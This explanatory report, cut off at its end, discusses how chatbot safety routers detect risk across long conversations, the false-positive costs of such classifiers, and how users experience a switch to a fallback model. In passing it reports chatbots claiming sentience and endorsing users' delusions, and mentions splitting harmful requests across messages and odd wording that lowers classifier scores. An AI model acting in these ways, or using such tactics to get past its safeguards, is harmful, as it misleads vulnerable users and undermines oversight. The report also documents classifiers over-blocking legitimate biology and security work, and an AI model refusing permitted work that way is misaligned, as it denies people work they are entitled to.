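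*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. One person discussed mental health diagnoses and new ideas in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, but the researchers confirmed suicidal thoughts in only 69 of roughly 217,000. A classifier that looked only for explicit statements about suicide would have had few messages to flag.

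Many of the warning signs were in the chatbots' replies, 21.2% of which misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. These claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. It's impossible to tell from the logs whether these messages kept people talking or appeared because the conversations were already long.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the problem by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks a safety rule, every message scores below the threshold when a classifier reads it alone, and a score that also uses the earlier messages would reach its own limit. The definition also covers deliberate misuse, in which someone spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless.

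*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) points out that people can lose sleep, withdraw from others or use a chatbot compulsively without anyone writing anything unsafe. No method of scoring messages would reliably catch harm that never shows in the text.

### Adding up small warnings

One way to catch slow escalation is to keep a running sum of the scores. Suppose the router switches models when a single message scores 0.7 or more, and a user sends these five messages:

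| Message | What the user mentions | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleeping badly | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Avoiding friends | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Trusting only the chatbot | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Missing work | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Feeling like a burden | 0.6 | 0.8 |

No message reaches 0.7, so the router never acts. The running sum follows this rule:

new sum = max(0, previous sum + score − 0.3)

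The baseline of 0.3 is roughly the score of an ordinary message, so only the excess over 0.3 adds to the sum. The sum can't fall below zero, which prevents low scores during a long, cheerful conversation from offsetting high scores later. If the service sets the limit for the sum at 0.6, the fifth message crosses it and the router switches models.

This method, called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), dates from a 1954 paper by Page. *SafeDream* (2026) uses it to detect attacks on chatbots, first converting each score to log-odds so that a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 counts much more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.59. For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest possible detection delay, but the proof assumes that each score is independent of the ones before it. Messages in a conversation are not independent, so a chatbot company would have to test the method on real conversations.

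The sum also grows in harmless conversations about grim subjects. If a nurse asks about overdoses and deaths on the ward and each message scores 0.35, the sum grows by 0.05 per message and reaches the limit at the twelfth. If a novelist's scenes about a suicidal character each score 0.4, the sum reaches the limit at the sixth message. Raising the baseline to 0.4 would keep both sums at zero, but the sum for the person in the table would then reach only 0.4, too low to trigger a switch.

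A running sum also loses the effect of earlier messages quickly. Suppose someone sends a worrying message that scores 0.6, then four ordinary ones about recipes and homework that score 0.1 each, and repeats this pattern all evening. Each worrying message raises the sum to 0.3, and the next two ordinary ones bring it back to zero, so the sum never exceeds 0.3, however many times the pattern repeats.

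### Signs scattered through an ordinary conversation

People reveal distress in this scattered way, and most chatbots respond poorly to it. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. No sign was meant to amount to a crisis by itself.

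Three mental health support workers helped design nine scenarios, and two of them set the minimum acceptable reply for each one. The researchers then ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and graded each model's last reply:

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested at least some support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97% | 87% | 99% |
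| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 26% | 4% | 57% |

In eight of the nine scenarios, the support workers expected more than a gentle suggestion to get help, so GPT-5.5 often detected the distress but responded too weakly. But four of the models met the support workers' standard far less often when the signs were spread out, even though the workers expected almost the same reply as when the signs came together. An Anthropic model graded the replies, which might have favored Claude, but its grades closely matched those of a researcher who checked 80 of them.

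Peart and colleagues tested the models without the classifiers and other safeguards that a chatbot company may add, so the results show what a person would get if the router never switched models. A missed switch matters much less when the default model is Claude Opus 5 than when it is Grok 4.3.

The difference may come from the companies' written rules. Anthropic asks Claude to protect the user's interests and offer information the user would want, while OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for. A model that follows OpenAI's rule might finish the recipe without addressing the missed meals. Peart and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

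Human services make the same mistake when they judge each event separately. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic homicides, in which practitioners in six cases said they might have judged the risk differently if someone had considered the earlier risk assessments together.

Gathering the signs in one place can help an AI model too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, wrote eight five-message conversations in which suicide risk grew, and four in which someone was very distressed but not suicidal. They gave them to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao in three ways, which produced 540 replies. Experts had decided in advance how soon each chatbot should direct the person to real-world help:

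| What the chatbot received | Directed the person to suitable help in time | Wrongly saw suicide risk in the other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest message | 10 of 24 | 7 of 60 replies |
| An ordinary chat, one message at a time | 12 of 24 | 11 of 60 replies |
| All the person's messages so far, in one prompt | 21 of 24 | 13 of 60 replies |

The gathered messages helped most at the third message, where the first meaningful sign of risk appeared. By then, chatbots given the gathered messages had responded suitably in 11 of 24 cases, compared with one of 24 in an ordinary chat. But they also suspected suicide risk in people who were not suicidal nearly twice as often as when they saw only the latest message.

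Some of the improvement may come from the gathered prompt's instruction to consider everything the person had said. The effect also varied widely between chatbots, with Doubao succeeding in seven more of its eight conversations with the gathered messages than in an ordinary chat, and ChatGPT succeeding in one fewer. The study is small, but it supports having a separate classifier read the person's messages together, at least when the default model is weak at connecting them.

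A long conversation can also make an explicit sign harder to detect. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 49 models and eight clinicians could identify the suicidal statements among 400 inserted into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, up to 200 turns deep. Every family of models did worse as the conversation got longer, while the clinicians did equally well at the start and at turn 200. However, eight of the nine commercial models still beat the clinicians at turn 200.

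This experiment is unusually relevant to routers because the models classified messages, as a router's classifier does, rather than replying to them. When the researchers repeated the instructions during long therapy conversations, the typical model recovered 89% of its lost accuracy. A service could easily repeat its classifier's instructions every few dozen messages to try for a similar improvement.

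### What a long history does to the replies

The default model's safeguards can weaken while no message is clear enough to trigger a switch. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, and said that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. A router that switches models for one message and then switches back would return the person to the default model just as it becomes less reliable.

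That October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. GPT-5's August version gave fewer good replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed steadier. The test ran to 40 turns, according to Morrin. That is long for a safety test, but Morrin notes that harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

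In May 2026, OpenAI reported further progress in long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually. It said the rate of safe replies rose by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so the 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

GPT-5.5's poor results in the test with scattered signs are consistent with these figures, because OpenAI had concentrated on suicide, self-harm and violence, while the signs in that test stopped short of a crisis. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026), an article about the nonprofit Transluce's simulated conversations, also reports that chatbots are getting better at detecting open statements of suicidal intent but still struggle with subtle signs over longer conversations.

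If a router eventually switches models, the fallback model continues a conversation that another model helped to write. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation by asking other models to write the replies in 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, taken from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions.

The original replies, most of them written by GPT-4o, showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86.2% of the cases tested for it. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, the rate was 50.3%. They had picked excerpts where the original chatbot did badly, so some improvement was likely. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is therefore more fairly compared with the 50.3% than with the original 86.2%. Even by that comparison, a late switch to a better model could still help a great deal.

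A switch would probably help less after a very long conversation. In one study, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behavior was only 2.6 percentage points lower at its high reasoning setting, a difference that could be due to chance. Making the same model reason for longer may therefore do little once a conversation has gone wrong.

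A model can also become too distant as the signs accumulate. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, a freely downloadable model. After seven messages that suggested suicide risk, the model was 16% as likely to invite the person to keep talking as after the first. Someone who had begun to open up might take this as rejection.

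### What the service has to remember

The crudest remedy is to stop conversations from getting long. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of chats with its Bing chatbot because long ones were more likely to drift from the intended tone, according to Morrin. But a cap cuts off harmless users too, and a person in distress can simply start another chat. The other remedies keep track of what has happened, and each has its own privacy cost and typical mistakes:

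| Remedy | Privacy cost | Likely to miss | Likely to flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the whole conversation | A second system reads everything, but needn't store anything new | Faint signs in a very long history | Conversations on a grim subject throughout |
| Score a summary | The service writes a note about the person's state | Anything the summary leaves out | People whom the summary describes wrongly |
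| Keep a running sum | The service stores one number, though it may reveal something about the person's health | Signs with ordinary messages in between | Long conversations that score slightly above the baseline |
| Remember across conversations | Sensitive information outlasts the chat it came from | People who log out or open a new account | People who have recovered, or who share an account |
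| Use account-level signals | The service builds a profile of the person's habits | New accounts with little history | People with unusual but harmless habits |

Scoring the whole conversation keeps the most information, but the computation required grows quickly as the conversation gets longer. If a classifier reads 100 messages of 100 tokens each, one at a time, it reads 10,000 tokens in total. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, it reads 505,000, unless the service can reuse its earlier work.

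Having a detector read the full conversation may be worthwhile. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik tested detectors on 972 three-message conversations, of which 750 were gradual attempts at misuse. They measured how often each detector rated a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier, read the full text and got 0.997, while their own small detector, which tracks changes from message to message, got 0.919. Llama Guard 3, another general classifier, got only 0.695, so access to the full text doesn't guarantee good results.

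A fixed weighted sum of the three signals that Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik tracked did much worse, scoring about 0.60 on a different set of conversations.

These scores are weak evidence about the nurse or the novelist, because the harmless conversations in the larger test came from a general collection of chats and weren't matched by subject to the harmful ones. Poorly matched tests can be badly misleading. In one older dataset, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had one, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly.

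In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are temporary notes about serious warning signs that carry over between conversations. In OpenAI's tests, when the signs appeared in separate conversations, the notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe replies by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a wrong note could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later chats.

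The notes go to the model that replies, but a router could use them too. Neither use would help someone who is gradually becoming delusional or dependent but shows no signs of suicide or violence, because OpenAI has so far limited this work to self-harm and harm to others.

A more private option is to score only the chatbot's replies. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at Microsoft for eight kinds of reply, including claims to be conscious and encouragement to replace human relationships. On test replies that a person had labeled, 86% of its flags were correct and it caught 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight kinds.

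The detector flagged 14.9% of the replies in 705 conversations from the group studied in *DelusionEval*, compared with 1.5% in a sample of ordinary chats. The flags also came in clusters. For example, after a reply that encouraged attachment to the chatbot, the next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. A service could count such flags over a conversation without analyzing what the user had written.

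*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method for children's chatbots. It estimates how each reply shifts the conversation's emotional tone, because repeated emotional reinforcement can deepen distress without any toxic language.

Role-play is a problem for detectors that read only the replies. When Akpinar and colleagues had an AI model judge replies from Replika, a companion chatbot, the model flagged 26.7% of them as claiming a physical body, largely because of stage directions such as one describing a hug. Akpinar and colleagues also warn against using the flags to judge particular users or conversations, but a router would have to judge particular conversations to decide when to switch.

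Account-level signals might reveal some harm that doesn't appear in the text. Hours of use and times of day, which OpenAI already uses to predict age, could indicate that someone has stopped sleeping, but a nurse working night shifts could produce the same pattern. A system that relies on past behavior may also do little for new users. Common Sense Media suspected this was why ChatGPT sent parents no alerts about explicit conversations on new accounts.

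Users lose even more privacy if a person reads the flagged chats, as OpenAI's reviewers do when a user seems to be planning to harm others. In August 2025, the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private.

Peart and colleagues suggest letting users turn on a mode that looks for signs of distress across their conversations. Users would first be told that the service will store and reuse what they say about their wellbeing. This would suit someone who knows they have bad periods and wants a warning, but a person who is becoming delusional may see no reason to turn it on.

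## How often are harmless requests switched, and at what cost?

A router that is more sensitive to signs of danger also switches more people who are in no danger. The number depends heavily on how rare the danger is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 500 in every million, contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it catches 450 of the 500 but also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless ones, so about 4% of its 10,445 flags are correct. OpenAI estimated that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages. If a classifier with the same error rates were used to detect those signs, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

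OpenAI compares detecting unsafe conversations to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

### What moving the threshold does

The table shows how the same million messages might divide at three thresholds. The rates are invented, but the pattern is typical:

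| Threshold | Risky messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 350 of 500 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 26% |
| Medium | 450 of 500 | 9,995 (1%) | 4% |
| Low | 485 of 500 | 49,975 (5%) | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 100 more risky messages but adds 8,995 false positives, or about 90 for each additional risky message caught. Lowering it from medium to low catches another 35 but adds 39,980 false positives, or more than 1,100 for each.

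Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If each flag at the medium threshold took someone three minutes to review, a million messages would create 522 hours of work. Switching models is far less of a burden, so a router can use a much lower threshold than a system that alerts a parent or a reviewer.

Adding a second stage to form a cascade can help more than changing the threshold. Suppose the second stage checks only the 10,445 messages flagged at the medium threshold, and confirms 90% of the risky ones and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 405 risky messages and about 500 harmless ones, so 45% of the final flags are correct. Together, the two classifiers catch more risky messages than the high threshold does, with half as many false positives. The gain is smaller if the same things, such as the word "overdose," mislead both classifiers.

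### Anthropic's safety margin

Real attackers are probably even rarer than people in distress. When Anthropic tried its cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. If ten of those million requests came from attackers and the system caught all ten, 98% of the flags would still have fallen on other people's requests.

Anthropic deliberately adds to these errors by using a safety margin. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly dangerous), where anything above 60 could really help an attacker. A company that trusted the scores completely would set the threshold at 60, but Anthropic would set it lower, perhaps at 40, leaving a margin from 40 to 60. Anthropic widened its margin for Fable 5, which in this example might mean lowering the threshold to 20.

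The margin catches dangerous requests that the classifier scores too low, and it makes jailbreaks less useful. If an attacker's odd wording lowers a dangerous request's score from 75 to 45, the request gets past a threshold of 60 but not one of 40. Anthropic says the June bypass of Fable 5 got no further than the margin.

Anthropic widened the margin because it considers Fable 5 without its safeguards better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It expected the false positives to frustrate people but wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly.

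The company also doubted that a classifier could tell good purposes from bad ones in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. Anthropic points out that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. A request from someone developing such a drug might look much like one from someone who wanted the toxin.

Switching so many harmless requests makes sense if missing a dangerous one does enough harm. If one missed request did as much harm as 10,000 wrong switches, it would be worth switching any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Almost any question about viruses might exceed that threshold.

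Anthropic uses "false positive" in two senses, which affects how its error rates should be read. When explaining the margin, the company used the term for any harmless request that the classifier blocks. In its safety report for Fable 5.1, it uses the term only for blocked requests that the classifier isn't intended to block. For example, a consultant who tests a client's network with permission is doing harmless work, but Fable 5.1 is designed to block it, so the block counts as a false positive only in the first sense. A company using the second sense could report very few false positives while switching a lot of legitimate security work.

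### What the published rates count

At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback at all. Outside testers found much higher rates. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives results from Artificial Analysis, from another testing company called Vals AI, and from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an independent test with exam questions. All of these figures are for Fable 5 as first released:

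| Source of the rate | Switched or refused | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Less than 5% | All sessions |
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% | Tasks in its Intelligence Index |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Long tasks for AI agents |
| Independent exam test | 36% | 120 questions in eight subjects |
| Vals AI | Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions |

These rates don't contradict each other, because each has a different denominator. Most people's sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, while Vals AI's last figure covers only those two subjects.

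The independent test shows the differences between subjects most clearly. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. A script put each question to Fable 5 in a separate session of Claude Code and asked for only the letter of the answer:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
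| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to restore an energy store after hard exercise. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so Fable 5's safeguards caused the blocks, not a problem with the questions or the script. With this setup, each block produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus.

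The overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects were tested. All 43 blocks came from four of the eight subjects, where Fable 5 blocked 72% of the questions. A test with more biology questions and fewer philosophy questions would have given a higher rate.

The test is better evidence of a broad blocking policy than of a faulty classifier. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch, so the classifier was mostly doing what the company intended. The test's write-up calls the blocks a "mis-fire" and stresses that high school biology did worse than virology, but the gap is only four questions, and one that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

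The result for computer security is also uncertain, because a classifier that blocks a fifth of such questions could still let 15 through by chance. These questions tested knowledge, while Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers screen mainly for practical work such as writing exploits. This difference may be why Vals AI got nearly the opposite result.

### Tests on real security work

Anthropic tested whether the cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5.1, released in September, missed harmful requests or flagged harmless ones. The classifiers flagged every request in a harmful set that covered both the uses Anthropic prohibits and high-risk dual use. A classifier that flagged everything would get the same score, so this result means little without a test on harmless work.

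For that test, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. An AI model picked out the purely defensive ones, such as those spent fixing known vulnerabilities or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

Anthropic also tested requests to search for vulnerabilities. It now wants to allow these searches in source code, where Fable 5.1 blocked fewer requests than Fable 5 and about as many as Opus 5. Anthropic wants to block searches of compiled programs, but Sonnet 5 missed some of them.

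These samples came from real use, so they are a better guide than exam questions to what a security worker would experience. But Anthropic used probes to find the vulnerability searches, so the sample excludes any they missed. An AI model also labeled which sessions were defensive, and it may have made some of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

### How a low average hides a high rate

Suppose biologists account for 30 of every 1,000 sessions, and the router switches 27 of those. It also switches 19 of the other 970. The overall rate is 4.6%, which fits Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, but the router switches 90% of the biologists' sessions and only about 2% of everyone else's.

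A restriction that affects little traffic overall can also affect a large share of some organizations' requests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that its original, hidden restriction on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. Their true rate could be much lower, since companies that develop AI probably send more requests than most, but the 0.03% average is a poor guide to it.

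The share of sessions affected can be much higher than the share of requests. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000 and a session has 50 requests, about 5% of sessions will contain at least one false positive, assuming the errors are independent. So the 0.05% of requests flagged in the Sonnet 4.5 trial can't be compared directly with the 5% of sessions for Fable 5. A session also counts once whether the switch came at the first message or the last, though an early switch can leave hours of work on the fallback model.

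### What switching does to benchmark scores

Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Vals AI counted Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

The higher score includes correct answers from both models. The gap between the two scores, about 38% of all the questions, must come from questions that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered correctly. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62% of the questions itself, and got at least 89% of those right.

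People using Anthropic's apps, where switching is automatic, would get results like the higher score, and developers who hadn't turned switching on in the API would get results like the lower one. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would do on the whole test without its safeguards.

On a broader set of tasks, counting Opus's answers made little difference. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index when they counted and 74.92% when they didn't. Like an average over all sessions, an overall index can hide the harm from switching.

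On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task, and Claude Code recorded this in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. The testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. They then reported separate pass rates:

| Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 did all the work | 22.8% |
| Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work | 17.6% |
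| All tasks combined | 22.0% |

GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all the tasks, slightly more than Fable 5. The published figures don't quite match. If the safeguards had diverted 35% of the tasks, the combined rate would be 21.0%, so the testers may have counted some tasks differently.

On the tasks that Fable 5 completed without a switch, it passed 22.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%, a difference of seven percentage points. This is a better measure of a switch's effect than the drop from 22.8% to 17.6%, which compares two groups of different tasks, one of which may have been harder. If Fable 5's lead is similar in the subjects that trigger the classifiers, a wrong switch would turn a success into a failure in roughly one long task out of 14. For a short factual question, a wrong switch may make almost no difference.

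### The fault that switched GPT-5.3-Codex users

In February 2026, a bug in OpenAI's system wrongly flagged some users of GPT-5.3-Codex for cyber misuse and sent their requests to GPT-5.2. One paying customer described the effect in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The customer had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of February 12, a week after its release, when it suddenly became much slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering.

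Codex did not yet notify users of this kind of switch. In a message quoted by a user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it planned to add a notice and told people to verify their identity to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. This meant some customers had to prove who they were because of OpenAI's mistake. The customer who had checked the logs later wrote that the switching had returned after verification.

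OpenAI appears to have fixed the bug quickly. But a faulty flag on an account does more damage than an ordinary false positive, because it can affect all the person's work, and rewording a request won't help.

Ordinary false positives continued after the fix. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* lists complaints from April 2026, including one from a user who was only reorganizing the interface of their own software and another from someone competing in a machine learning contest. Code that handles logins, network traffic or browser cookies often triggered the classifier, presumably because attackers work with the same things. The complaints show what kinds of harmless work could trigger it, but not how often, since people whose sessions went smoothly had no reason to complain.

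After the switch, these users got slower replies from GPT-5.2, which was worse at programming and more likely to refuse security questions. Someone doing legitimate security work could therefore lose the better model and then get no answer from the weaker one. Companies that must record which model produced their code couldn't rely on the model named in their settings, because a different one might have written it.

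### What the companies have corrected

OpenAI has used complaints to adjust its classifier. Its staff told the user with the interface problem that the report would help them tune the classifier.

Anthropic's first changes to Fable 5 made false positives more likely. When the company replaced the hidden restriction on AI development with a visible switch, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The classifier it built to stop the June bypass also increased their number.

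Anthropic later loosened its restrictions, allowing source code searches with Opus 5 in July and with Fable 5.1 in September.

The August update to Fable 5's biology classifier helped some people much more than others. With 85% fewer switches, a student who used to be switched 20 times a week might now be switched three times, or fewer if the questions came from a textbook. A virologist might notice little difference, because dual-use questions still trigger a switch. Anthropic said at the time that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

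According to Logan Kelly of the software company Waxell, Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. That figure includes correct interventions, so false positives may have fallen by more or less than 60%. Some of the drop probably comes from the decision to allow source code searches, which reduces switches without making the classifier better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic still gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking than Fable 5.

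Finding these errors reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of its private questions.

Fewer switches could also mean more missed harmful requests. For cybersecurity, the perfect score on harmful requests is some evidence against this, at least for requests like those in the test. For biology, Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement didn't include the share of such requests that the old and new classifiers missed.

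## What does the user experience when another model takes over?

After a switch, justified or not, the user is suddenly talking to a different model in the same chat window. The new model may know less, give advice more freely or write in a noticeably different style.

The difference in knowledge is the easiest to measure. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, got 59.0% of them right without tools, and Opus 4.8 got 49.8%. So a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would replace a right answer with a wrong one on at least 9% of these questions.

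Models also differ in how willing they are to give advice. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran scripted ten-message conversations with several OpenAI models and had an AI system score the replies. One score measured how safe the advice was, and a model lost points for giving advice that should come from a professional. When the user described panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 out of 10 and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family, scored 7.64. If a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine, GPT-4o might therefore tell them to see a doctor, while GPT-5-mini might give a direct opinion.

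The new model can read the earlier messages but not the private reasoning behind the replies, and it may use those messages differently. For example, it may drop a nickname or running joke that the default model had kept up for weeks.

When another model takes over, the chat window and the product's name stay the same, so the change can look to the user like one speaker changing character. The new model may add to this impression by apologizing for the earlier replies, or defending them, as if it had written them.

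In an invented example, a woman has been chatting for weeks with a model she calls Juno, mostly about her awful landlord. One evening she writes that she feels sick with worry about her mother's scan the next day.

- **Before the switch**, the default model might have written: "Oh no, that came round fast. Do you want to talk about it, or shall I insult your landlord until you fall asleep?"
- **After the switch**, the fallback model writes: "I'm sorry you're experiencing this. Waiting for medical results can be stressful. If you feel overwhelmed, consider contacting a friend or a mental health professional."

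When she asks what to pack for the hospital, the default model answers and the jokes return. The fallback model's reply was reasonable, but she may feel that Juno became distant just when she said something personal, and she may decide not to bring it up again.

### What GPT-4o users objected to

Many of the people who protested in September 2025 had already lost GPT-4o once. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 that August, and users campaigned under #keep4o until the company restored it for paying customers a few days later. The router then replaced GPT-4o in emotional conversations, where many of them valued it most.

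ChatGPT users complained that the replies lost their warmth after the switch and that they no longer got the model they had chosen and paid for. Some felt OpenAI was treating adults like children, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. The Decoder reported that questions about the model's persona or awareness also triggered a switch, so people who had given ChatGPT a name and a character were especially likely to notice.

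Users also objected that ChatGPT didn't tell them when it switched models. In an August 8 update that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI had promised to make it "more transparent about which model is answering." Seven weeks later, the company was testing a router that switched models without notifying users.

In OpenAI's reply, Turley compared the switches to the company's existing practice of sending hard questions to reasoning models, and said it wanted to learn from real use before a wider rollout. This did little about the complaints, because Turley offered neither notice of a switch nor a way to opt out, and users still had to ask which model was active.

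### What studies of the protest found

Three studies of social media posts measured how often GPT-4o users expressed attachment to the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined reactions to its removal in August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered eight months of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, including the September routing and the model's final removal in February 2026.

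| Study | Posts | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English, from 381 accounts | About 27% |
| *The GPT-4o Shock* | Japanese and English posts | 78.4% in Japanese, 38.2% in English |
| Wu | 57,419 that were clear enough to classify | About 15% |

The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. Wu's figure covers only posts that gave trust, emotional support or a relationship as a reason to keep GPT-4o, while Lai counted any post that described a bond with it. The gap between Japanese and English posts within one study is harder to explain this way, and suggests a switch may upset some groups of users much more than others.

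Many people in Lai's sample were attached to one particular model rather than to ChatGPT. One user wrote of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this person, a fallback model that kept Rui's name and remembered every conversation would still be someone else. Others described relying on GPT-4o for work or other tasks (about 13% of posts), including one who called it a partner in their creative business.

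Wu's study gives the best indication of what people disliked about routing. In about 5,700 posts, people demanded that OpenAI stop or reverse changes to the model's behavior, a category that includes routing, safety mechanisms and other restrictions. They argued that the alternatives weren't good enough in 39% of these posts and mentioned GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies in 30%, but mentioned trust or a relationship in only 12%. A better fallback model might therefore satisfy some of these critics, even if it couldn't replace a companion.

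Losing a choice seems to have caused a separate kind of anger. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, such as consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to express grief. Some overlap is unsurprising because choice and rights are similar ideas, but the result suggests that letting people choose could reduce their anger without reducing their grief.

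None of these studies can show how many ChatGPT users minded the switches. People who post under a protest hashtag already want to keep the model, and a few accounts can write a large share of the posts. Wu also classified the posts with an AI model, GPT-4o mini, and has so far checked only its coding of reasons, on a sample of 200.

### Did the newer models have less empathy?

Keeman and Keeman tested the complaint that OpenAI's newer models had lost their empathy. They used 14 scenarios, including grief, self-harm and a lonely person growing dependent on the chatbot, and ran each one five times per model. This produced 2,100 replies, scored from 1 to 10:

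| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
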